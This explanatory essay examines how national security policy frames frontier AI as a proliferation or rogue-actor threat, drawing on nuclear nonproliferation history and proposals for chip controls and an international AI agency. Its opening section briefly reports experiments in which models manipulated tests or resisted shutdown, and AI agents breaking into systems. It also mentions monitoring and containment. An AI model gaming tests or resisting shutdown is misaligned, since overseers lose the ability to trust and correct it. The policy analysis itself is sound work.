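# Powerful AI as a Proliferation or Rogue-Actor Threat in National Security Policy

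## What does it mean to call AI a proliferation threat or a rogue actor?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have long treated artificial intelligence as a tool for tasks such as sorting images, guiding drones or defending networks. In the 2020s, officials and analysts also began to describe frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, as a security danger in itself, using terms from two older areas of policy. "Proliferation" comes from nuclear weapons policy, where it means the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals. "Rogue actor" draws on policy towards "rogue" states and terrorists, who governments believe are not held back by normal restraints.

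People who call AI a proliferation threat or a rogue actor may mean any of three dangers. A hostile government may obtain an AI capability and use it against its rivals. A terrorist or criminal group may obtain one and do damage that once required the resources of a state. Or an AI system may itself act outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop or correct, which specialists call loss of control. People use "rogue" for the state, the group and the AI system alike, so it helps to check which one a speaker means.

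| Threat | Who acts | What spreads | Whom deterrence can reach | Which policy follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state gains an AI capability | A government, its armed forces and its spies | Chips, trained models, engineers and their know-how | The government, which has territory and forces to lose | Export controls, tighter security at AI companies, military deterrence, treaties |
| A terrorist or criminal group gains one | The group, or a single person | A usable model, or an account on one | The group only in part; more easily the states that shelter or supply it | Limits on what models will help with, checks on customers, policing, better defences |
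| An AI system acts on its own | The system | Possibly nothing; at worst, copies of the system | Its developer and the government that hosts it; nobody knows whether threats could move the system | Testing, monitoring, containment, the means to shut it down |

A policy that suits one row can be useless in another. Deterrence works by threatening something an opponent values. A government always has something to threaten, but a small group may not, or investigators may never identify its members. Keeping chips from a foreign rival does nothing about a system that escapes its developer's control at home.

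The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, published *Converging Risks* in 2026. The paper first advises policymakers to ask whether a proposal treats the actor as humans, humans working with AI systems, or the systems themselves. It also borrows a rule of thumb from threat analysis, that a threat is intent multiplied by capability. The rule is easy to apply to states and groups, since the intent is human and AI adds to the capability. It is harder to apply to an AI system, because its intent is disputed. Researchers have shown models manipulating tests or resisting shutdown in controlled experiments. Critics answer that the experimenters often set up artificial situations that invited such behaviour. But in 2026 AI agents also broke into real computer systems, so the argument is no longer only about experiments.

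Which row a person worries about depends a good deal on what they expect of the technology. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes people who see AI as a powerful but "normal" technology, and the human user as the main source of danger, from people who expect increasingly autonomous systems and so see the system itself as a possible adversary. A third camp thinks the whole subject is overhyped and worries more about fraud and wasted money. The rows also overlap. States work through contractors, volunteers and criminal proxies, partly so that they can deny involvement, and a group that steals a model may lose control of it.

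### What there is to spread

Developers train a model by running a vast number of calculations on text, images and other data. This produces a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and a thief can copy the weights without the owner losing them.

"Compute" means the specialised chips needed to train and run a model, and the calculations done on them. Because the chips are physical goods, customs officers can stop them at a border, which they cannot do with a file.

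Most users have only remote access to a frontier model. They send requests over the internet, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two of its models under a US export order in June 2026.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards. The developer also cannot rely on guardrails, the measures built into or around a model to stop harmful use, because people who have the weights can often remove those measures with further training.

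Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. It transfers some of the stronger model's ability without copying its weights, and requires only remote access to that model or a collection of its answers.

"AI proliferation" can refer to the theft of a model, a shipment of chips, a free download, a subscription or many questions sent to somebody else's model. Guards at a data centre can help prevent theft, but they can't stop people from downloading a model that is freely available.

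### How nuclear nonproliferation works

In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, US President Kennedy (1963) explained why he kept pursuing a ban on nuclear tests after years of failed talks. Four countries then had nuclear weapons. He said he was haunted by the feeling that ten might have them by 1970, and he could see a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" did. Policies that try to slow or prevent that spread are called nonproliferation. Governments developed them over about four decades, with each addition meant to close a gap in the earlier ones.

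The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* divides its parties into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anybody or help other states make them. All the other parties promise not to acquire them. In return, they keep their right to peaceful nuclear energy, with access to equipment, materials and scientific information, and every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The exchange is lopsided because inspectors can check whether a country has diverted plutonium from a reactor, but it is much harder to check whether a country is negotiating in good faith, and the five accepted no deadline for disarmament.

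The treaty's inspections, called "safeguards", track nuclear material, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium and both are hard to make without large plants. Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), declares its nuclear material and opens it to inspectors, who check its records against their own measurements and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Safeguards work better at declared sites than at hidden ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities, and the agency responded with an Additional Protocol that widens inspectors' access in the states that accept it. *Rebels without a conscience* (Homolar, 2011) describes how North Korea agreed in 1992 to inspections of its whole programme, US intelligence pointed to plutonium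 work at two undeclared sites, and North Korea began to turn inspectors away in January 1993.

The third layer of controls restricts sellers. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members share lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them.

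Under these rules, a buyer that accepts inspection may buy. Cold War trade controls were instead meant to keep a rival weaker. At the same news conference, Kennedy defended the "Co-Com list" of strategic goods that Western countries withheld from the Communist bloc, and admitted that allies who wanted the trade kept pressing to dilute it. No promise or inspection would have gained the Soviet Union access to those goods. US controls on advanced chips for China, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as an effort to limit Chinese access to frontier compute, look more like Co-Com than like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, even though they are often described in the language of nonproliferation.

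The NPT bars the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from giving weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", including terrorist groups, but it does not require governments to police their own engineers and traders. This gap became hard to ignore in early 2004, when the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan confessed to running a network that sold enrichment technology abroad. That April the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all UN members, including those outside the NPT, to deny support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to criminalize such efforts, and to keep effective controls over sensitive materials and exports. A committee collects reports on what governments have done. The resolution has no penalties of its own, and a poor country with a long coastline may pass the laws in good faith but be unable to enforce them.

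Interdiction, or stopping a suspicious cargo in transit, is used when the other layers have failed. In 2003 the United States and ten partners started the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments agree to use their existing legal powers to board and search ships and aircraft. That October, German and Italian authorities diverted the ship *BBC China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts from Khan's network to Libya. The Libyan government gave up its weapons programme two months later, but it had already been negotiating with Britain and the United States for months, so the seizure was only part of the reason.

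Counterproliferation is coercive action against a capability that is already spreading. It ranges from interdiction, at the mild end, to sabotage and bombing. The Iranian case suggests that bombing is not a reliable remedy. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judged in November that US and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, and to coerce its government into giving up the nuclear programme through negotiation, had so far not succeeded.

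Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### The record

SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, counts nine nuclear-armed states: the five recognized by the treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That is five more than in 1963, but well below the 15 to 25 that Kennedy warned of. South Africa built a handful of bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty.

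It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban when he gave his numbers, so he had good reason to exaggerate the danger of going without one. Bombs are also expensive, and American protection gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to build their own. Three of the four newcomers never joined the treaty and so were never bound by it, while the fourth joined, violated it and then left. The regime probably made acquisition slower and easier to detect and gave undecided governments a reason to abstain, but could not stop a determined one.

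The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold a review conference about every five years. The one that closed on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without consensus, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed meeting on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops occupied. In 2026 much of the dispute concerned a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, according to diplomats who attended and were cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The US delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran refused, and complained that an earlier passage condemning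 the attacks on its inspected facilities had been removed. The conference president saw no agreement and never put the draft forward.

Besides Iran, the parties quarrelled over the nuclear powers' own arsenals. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon states working together to strip specific commitments on those arsenals from the draft, which many other states resented. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February without a successor. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that it was wrong for the nuclear powers to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless. She also pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's obligations remain in force for its 191 parties. Still, three failed conferences in a row suggest that a regime of this type would be much harder to negotiate from scratch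 today than it was in 1968.

### Where "rogue" comes from

The "rogue" vocabulary is newer than that of proliferation, and mostly American. Homolar found that in the 1970s US policymakers used "rogue", "pariah" and "outlaw" for governments that brutalised their own people, such as Pol Pot's in Cambodia and Idi Amin's in Uganda. In 1985 President Reagan tied such regimes to terrorism and named Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua. He did not name Iraq, which the United States was then supporting in its war against Iran. Weapons of mass destruction became part of the idea as the Cold War ended, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the North Korean crisis of 1993–94 helped to link them with terrorism and domestic brutality.

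The best-known statement came from Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser. In *Confronting Backlash States*, Lake (1994) described Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya as resisting a worldwide movement towards democracy and free markets, and called on the United States to contain and eventually transform them. He listed traits they shared, including aggression, repression, the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction and "a chronic inability to engage constructively with the outside world".

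Critics replied that the category reflected hostility to Washington. *Post–cold War Policy*, in the reference work American Foreign Relations, reconstructs four informal tests: seeking weapons of mass destruction, supporting terrorism, abusing one's own citizens and stridently criticising the United States. The last poses little danger to anyone. By the same account, Cuba was on the list because Cuban American voters had influence, while Pakistan was left off because of its old ties with Washington and Syria because American diplomats hoped for its help in Arab-Israeli peace talks. The membership was also uncertain. MERIP's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998), a critical account of US military policy, lists five states, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria, and omits Cuba.

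The charge of irrationality mattered more because it bears on deterrence. Homolar describes how US officials came to present these governments as unpredictable adversaries whom ordinary norms, such as the taboo on using nuclear weapons, would not restrain. American conduct at the time suggests that officials nonetheless believed North Korea could weigh costs and benefits. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered air strikes and tougher sanctions against the North, but was deterred by the risk that it would invade the South. The administration instead made a deal in which the North would freeze its weapons programme in exchange for fuel, food and two reactors less suited to bomb-making.

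Some of the states called rogue were still dangerous. Iraq invaded its neighbour, and North Korea is now one of the nine nuclear-armed states. Homolar grants that such states may be a real threat, but asks why the world's only superpower put several poor and militarily inferior countries at the centre of its defence planning. She argues that planners facing budget cuts after the Soviet collapse needed a new reason to keep forces large enough for two regional wars at once. MERIP makes much the same point about military budgets. These criticisms are stronger against the label's claim about how these governments think than against the claim that some of them were dangerous.

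The label also caused problems for the people who used it. O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, called it "a pejorative designation, not an analytical one", which helped rouse support at home but implied that the countries were beyond rehabilitation and so left punishment as the only option. Punishment had mostly disappointed, since covert action had not removed a single targeted regime and European governments kept trading with the targeted countries. Litwak, in *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy*, likewise found the policy selective, slow to adapt to changed conditions and unpopular with America's major allies. The Clinton administration switched to "states of concern" in June 2000, but President George W. Bush's "axis of evil" revived the older idea within two years. O'Sullivan suggested applying the word to particular behaviour instead of whole regimes, so that a government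 would have something to gain by stopping.

Her advice applies reasonably well to AI. Someone who calls a system "rogue" because it evaded a shutdown command is reporting something that engineers can investigate, but calling it a "rogue actor" implies settled hostility. That is harder to establish for AI than it was for North Korea. Everybody agreed that Kim Il-sung had intentions and argued about what they were, while people still dispute whether AI systems have intentions at all.

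### What the label does

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, offers a theory of how such labels work. It uses the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. Someone with authority, usually in government, declares that something of great value, such as the state or the nation, faces a threat to its survival. The attempt succeeds only if an audience, perhaps a legislature or the public, accepts the claim. The government can then act outside the usual rules, with more secrecy, less debate and powers that people would otherwise refuse it.

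Securitisation theory does not settle whether the threat is real, which people on both sides of AI policy sometimes forget. A government may securitise a threat that does not exist, or fail to securitise one that is real and approaching. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, but they accepted that emergency treatment is sometimes right. In Homolar's account of "rogue states", the invasion of Kuwait mattered so much because it seemed to confirm a scenario that American planners had already drawn up. That history is a warning that officials who have a plan, budget and staff for one problem are apt to see that problem in new events.

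How a government frames AI determines which agency takes charge, which law it applies and what remedy it pursues. Imagine a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in banking software. If the model is treated as a faulty product, a regulator can set standards and courts can make the developer pay for damage. If it is treated as a proliferating capability, export licensing officials take charge, and the natural remedy is to keep the model away from certain foreigners. If it is treated as a hostile actor, or as a capability about to reach one, the military and intelligence agencies can claim a role, and the government may consider disruption or attack. Each frame also leaves something out. Export controls, for example, do not stop a domestic criminal from using the model against a bank.

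The security frames have considerable merit because they bring money, urgency and people who have spent their careers keeping dangerous things out of dangerous hands. Objections to the nuclear version in particular grew in the autumn of 2026. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argued that governing AI at home was harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same had been true of nuclear weapons. Perry World House argued that armed forces gain less from inventing or acquiring a technology than from working it into their training, doctrine and routines, which they do slowly. On that view, a rival army with a stolen frontier model may take years to get much out of it. A criminal gang has no doctrine to rewrite, so the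 same theft could matter much sooner in the second row of the table than in the first.

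## Why is AI compared to nuclear weapons, and what policy is drawn from the comparison?

Politicians, AI executives and scholars all compare AI with nuclear weapons, but they draw different policies from the comparison. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that a candidate for UN secretary-general made that call in September 2026. The next month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described three possible futures to his staff. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the American outlet The Information, lists them as an international agency modelled on the IAEA, a merger of the leading AI laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everybody else. Altman leaned towards the agency and opposed the single company. He also told staff that OpenAI must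 not give up its competitive position in the meantime.

Each of these futures has a precedent in nuclear history. The IAEA was founded in 1957. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for bombs and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with the bomb, though it did not use that lead to stop the Soviet Union from building one. So someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons has not yet said which policy they recommend.

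### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons about AI from the nuclear past. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports that combined AI with nuclear terms, then followed up their reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI, drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions, examined a nuclear case or theory properly, and made recommendations.

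These rules favour people who found something in nuclear history worth writing a paper about. Several critics of the analogy made their case in magazine and newspaper articles, which Hatz cites but did not search for. So although the review is a good guide to how researchers use the comparison, it does not reliably show how many experts accept it.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. Some study the years when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but governments had not yet worked out how to control it. Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard had limited success at best in persuading his colleagues to keep fission research secret. Ord found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build something very powerful, trusting secrecy to keep their rivals far behind.

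Works on international strategy borrow ideas about arms races and deterrence. Most avoid calling the AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy and is not a particular weapon. Stafford and colleagues modelled it instead as a cross between an arms race and a race for a patent. In their model, spending on safety could increase the danger, because it encouraged developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

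A third group of works covers international institutions, especially the IAEA, and verification, which is how one government checks that another is keeping an agreement. The remaining works, which are the most optimistic, look at nuclear power plants rather than weapons. Wasil and colleagues want developers to show that the risk from a system stays below a limit fixed in advance, as nuclear regulators require. Trout examines nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for any accident but limits what it must pay, and backs that payment with insurance or a government guarantee.

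Hatz concludes that critics are right about the differences between AI and nuclear technology but wrong to think that these make the comparison useless. Nuclear strategy provides terms for discussing rivalry under the threat of catastrophe. Nuclear history also offers warnings and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, as the Baruch Plan shows. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals to view any AI plan that locks in one country's lead the same way. Zaidi and Dafoe stress instead that between 1944 and 1951 great powers seriously discussed ideas that would normally have sounded naive.

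This is a good defence of studying nuclear history but a weaker defence of copying nuclear policy, which most politicians who use the comparison seem to have in mind. If successes show what to imitate and failures show what to avoid, then nothing in nuclear history could be evidence against the analogy. Hatz also repeats a more basic caution from the works, that there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it to find out which policies mattered.

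### Danger, spread and institutions

Much of the disagreement over the analogy comes from conflating three claims: that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, that it spreads in the same way, and that the same kinds of institution would control it. The third claim matters most for policy.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, since a failure of either could be catastrophic and irreversible. But a bomb needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas a model spreads easily once somebody releases its weights. Makrehchi concludes that AI rules must operate at "software speed" and that arms-control-style treaties may be too slow.

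Other people want nuclear-style institutions for AI without thinking that AI is nearly as dangerous as a bomb. Requiring developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before they operate it could be sensible even for a technology whose worst accident was the size of an industrial disaster. The arguments in most of the works in Hatz's domestic category would still hold if every prediction of an AI apocalypse were false.

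The case for nuclear-style AI institutions depends much more on how AI spreads than on how dangerous it is. Where nuclear inspection works, it does so because inspectors can weigh the materials that every bomb needs. Biological weapons could also kill millions, but the 1972 convention banning them has no inspectorate, partly because a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample. Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe therefore justifies looking for controls, but it gives little reason to expect nuclear-style ones to work.

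### The programme in "Superintelligence Strategy"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the fullest nonproliferation programme for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect the great powers to deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), while continuing to compete economically and militarily. Nonproliferation is meant for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, whose intentions they consider too unpredictable for deterrence. They therefore want to limit what these actors can do.

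**Compute security** protects advanced chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Buyers with a good record might be exempt if they reported every time they resold or moved chips. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were in their recorded locations, with help from tamper-evident cameras like those nuclear inspectors use. They would also confirm that owners had destroyed their obsolete chips. The precedents are the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls on the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons.

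Unlike uranium, a chip can also report its location. A computer at a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Several such computers in different places can narrow the location enough to tell which country the chip is in. Anyone who extracts the secret code inside the chip, however, can answer from somewhere else.

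Hendrycks and colleagues would add other locks through firmware, the basic software closest to the hardware. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a new digital permit, or might be blocked from connecting to chips outside an approved list, which would make it hard to assemble a large unauthorised cluster. They expect such measures to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to be unbreakable.

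This part of the programme is meant to stop terrorist groups and small pariah states, but the smuggling example that Hendrycks and colleagues give involves China. In it, a facility in Singapore buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them there. Elsewhere they hope that China will guard its own chips out of self-interest, and recall that the United States paid to secure loose nuclear material in Russia after the Soviet collapse. Washington can try to keep chips from China while asking it to guard those it has, but China may reasonably wonder which of the two Washington wants. A terrorist group is also unlikely to buy tens of thousands of chips. It would more plausibly steal or download a model that somebody else had trained.

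**Information security** is meant to protect model weights and the research ideas behind them from well-resourced terrorists, and from employees who might release the weights because they believe everybody should have them. Companies would restrict the weights to staff who need them, vet those staff and watch for insider threats. Governments would permit more thorough background checks and share intelligence about hackers. The precedent is the secrecy around nuclear weapon designs, and the clearances and continuous monitoring required of people who work with them.

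Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist, and compare it with the Biological Weapons Convention. They consider publication more dangerous than theft by a superpower, because published weights are permanently available to everyone. They do not try to stop the most capable states from stealing models. They think this would take years of extreme effort and require removing many foreign researchers, since a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals.

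That precedent is not encouraging, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, and the convention had no inspectors to catch it. A ban on releasing weights would be easier to police in one respect, because anyone can see a public release. But it would need the agreement of every country whose companies release powerful models, and Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) had already suggested in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that the best open-weight model in the world might be Chinese.

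**AI security** aims to restrict the dangerous capabilities of models that the public can use remotely. Developers would train a model to refuse requests that would help terrorists, scan questions and answers for dangerous material, and build in "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests that it is working on a weapon. A virologist with a legitimate reason could get fuller access after an identity check. Companies that make DNA to order already screen customers in this way to avoid supplying dangerous pathogens. Some chemical plants automatically neutralise a hazardous substance if somebody tries to extract it without permission.

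A nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing suits AI, because the best protective measures may change every year and few government agencies have the expertise to keep up. They prefer mandatory government testing and a legal presumption that a developer is partly responsible if somebody uses its model to cause great harm. Liability gives a company a reason to take more precautions than a regulator requires. It works less well for harms so large that no company could pay for them, which is why nuclear liability law has often involved public money.

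AI security also includes measures against loss of control, such as monitoring and containment, which have been compared to control rods in reactors and the graded safety levels of biological laboratories. These measures guard against the AI system itself rather than a thief or a customer, so "nonproliferation" is a rather loose name for them.

### Offering something in return

Governments usually want something in return for accepting limits on AI, whereas terrorists are offered nothing for being kept away from it. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title and much of its approach from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and led to the creation of the IAEA.

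Members of Chips for Peace would make three linked commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer countries that would otherwise miss out. Together they would also deny chips, large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous model weights to countries that stayed outside, so that no country could gain by attracting developers with lax rules. The shared benefits are meant to compensate for the restrictions, and might include cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help design the sharing arrangements, since many people in poorer countries feel that the nuclear version of this bargain fell short of its promises.

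He also points out that if the benefits include chips or weights, a country could join, collect them and leave. The nuclear bargain has the same weakness, as North Korea showed when it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Remote access to a model is safer to offer because the supplier can switch it off, but that may also make governments reluctant to depend on it.

O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international regulator run their AI industries. He proposes that they instead negotiate common standards and put them into national law, with a central organisation and fellow members checking each country's work. He compares this partly to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and has its members review each other. A country that failed to comply could be expelled and lose its supply of chips. O'Keefe admits that the arrangement could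 at first look much like the Cold War's Co-Com controls.

The Biden administration took one step in this direction in its final days. Its "AI diffusion rule" divided countries into three groups and governed the sale of the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced model weights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

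### An atomic energy agency for AI

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" became common in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders and the UN secretary-general both favoured the idea. Many early versions were only a sentence or two long, but Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worked one out in detail. His International AI Agency would write standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies and countries followed them, and help spread the technology's benefits. To enforce the standards, members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows nuclear exports only under safeguards.

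The agency would grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test models and compare results. Governments would agree on common standards at international summits, and monitoring would begin with simple checks on whether companies had published what they promised. A later method would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor could detect this without seeing what the chip was computing. In-person inspections would come last. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not have its standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding.

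He answers three objections. Some critics say that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima, and he replies that testing will produce evidence to settle the matter. Others say that software is intangible, and he replies that training it requires enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a city. He also rejects the view that the IAEA has failed, citing its success in building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. The reply about training is the strongest of the three, though it applies only to models that nobody has trained yet. The reply about evidence is optimistic, because governments can read the same test results and still disagree about what to do, particularly if one of them is ahead.

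Belfield thinks an AI agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, given US-Chinese rivalry, American fears of espionage and Chinese anger at the chip controls. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was a member of the IAEA from the beginning. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An agency without China would be more like a group of supplier countries than the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal by Robinson (2025) that would instead start with negotiations between the United States and China, leading to an initial agency convened by the UN by 2028.

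*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as well as the IAEA. That body sorts chemicals into lists by risk and can carry out "challenge inspections" at the request of a member that suspects another of cheating. Trager and colleagues, whose plan Belfield discusses, would have an organisation certify whole countries, as the international civil aviation body does, instead of inspecting companies and data centres. This would be less intrusive but would rely more on each government's honesty about its own companies.

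The proposals under discussion in late 2026 were more modest. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that September, called for a way to align national and international standards, with common measurements and incident-reporting rules, and wanted the United States to lead. Huxiu's article also describes a plan by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a frontier AI standards body. They hoped to launch it around the end of the year but had not yet agreed whether it would test models itself or leave that to others. Even if it succeeds, a body set up by the companies it examines would be much less independent than the IAEA.

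### Zelikow's coalition

Zelikow and colleagues take the danger seriously but reject most of the policy model used for nuclear weapons. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former US diplomat, wrote the proposal with legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, RAND Corporation head Jason Matheny, and Eric Schmidt, who three months later co-authored the plan to treat chips like enriched uranium.

They object that companies control the most advanced AI, so governments are in no position to bargain over it. They consider it premature to divide the world into nuclear-style "haves" and "have nots" when the supposed haves have not settled their own principles. They also think that arrangements open to all countries, such as the biological and chemical weapons conventions, have a poor record. Arms control was slow even when it worked. The United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach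 their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and did so only after the worst of their confrontation had passed.

Their alternative starts with a small group of allies built around the British and American AI safety institutes. The group would study what "the worst people in the world" might do with the best available models and prepare defences. It would have to go beyond testing commercial products, because an enemy might train a model on military or criminal data that no company has. So the allies would build and test models capable of terrible harm, much as vaccine researchers sometimes handle the pathogens they are trying to defeat. Zelikow and colleagues call this a "morally challenging necessity". They believe that the resulting files would be among the most dangerous in the world and that no company could protect them well enough without government help.

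Around this core they imagine a wider AI Compute Suppliers' Group, which China could join if it set up a safety institute, and a still wider scientific panel to share knowledge about risks. They mention a bargain much like O'Keefe's but take no position on it. The arrangement's advantage is that it can begin with two governments that already cooperate. Its main weakness is that a defensive alliance gives outsiders no assurance about what its members are doing. A rival that learned of secret work on harmful models would be unlikely to trust that the work was defensive.

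### Why supporters put so much weight on chips

All of these plans rely to some extent on controlling chips, and the case for doing so is their supporters' strongest argument. Advanced AI chips are physical goods that customs officers can stop. They are also expensive and extremely hard to make, and only a few companies know how.

According to Belfield, each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. On these figures, the AI chokepoint is narrower than the one nuclear suppliers have controlled, with some success, for half a century. O'Keefe reports that in 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only one that could build the machines needed to print their finest patterns. The United States and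 its allies accounted for more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's value.

The controls could also leave most of the computer industry alone. In earlier work, Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up roughly one in 400,000 chips, so officials wouldn't need to track the chips in phones or washing machines. A basic registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Countries also can't easily stockpile chips before the rules tighten. AI chips fall behind the best available within a few years, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands, so a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. Suppliers can therefore keep asking for good behaviour after the first sale.

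Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, studied the checks used in nuclear arms control and reached a similar conclusion. He argued that AI agreements could be about as verifiable as nuclear ones if governments focused on chips and developed the verification methods in advance.

The supporters acknowledge limits to their case. O'Keefe says that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does, so every restriction on them disrupts more legitimate activity. He also says that if China builds an independent chip industry, his scheme would be much weaker unless China joined. Belfield acknowledges that the controls give China a reason to try, though he judged in 2024 that self-sufficiency was years or decades away. His case assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of compute. He accepts that it would be much weaker if researchers found ways to do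 much more with fewer chips or to spread training across many small sites.

### What has no counterpart

Most nuclear tools have a possible AI counterpart, but few of these exist in full.

| Nuclear tool | Its purpose | AI counterpart | Where it stands |
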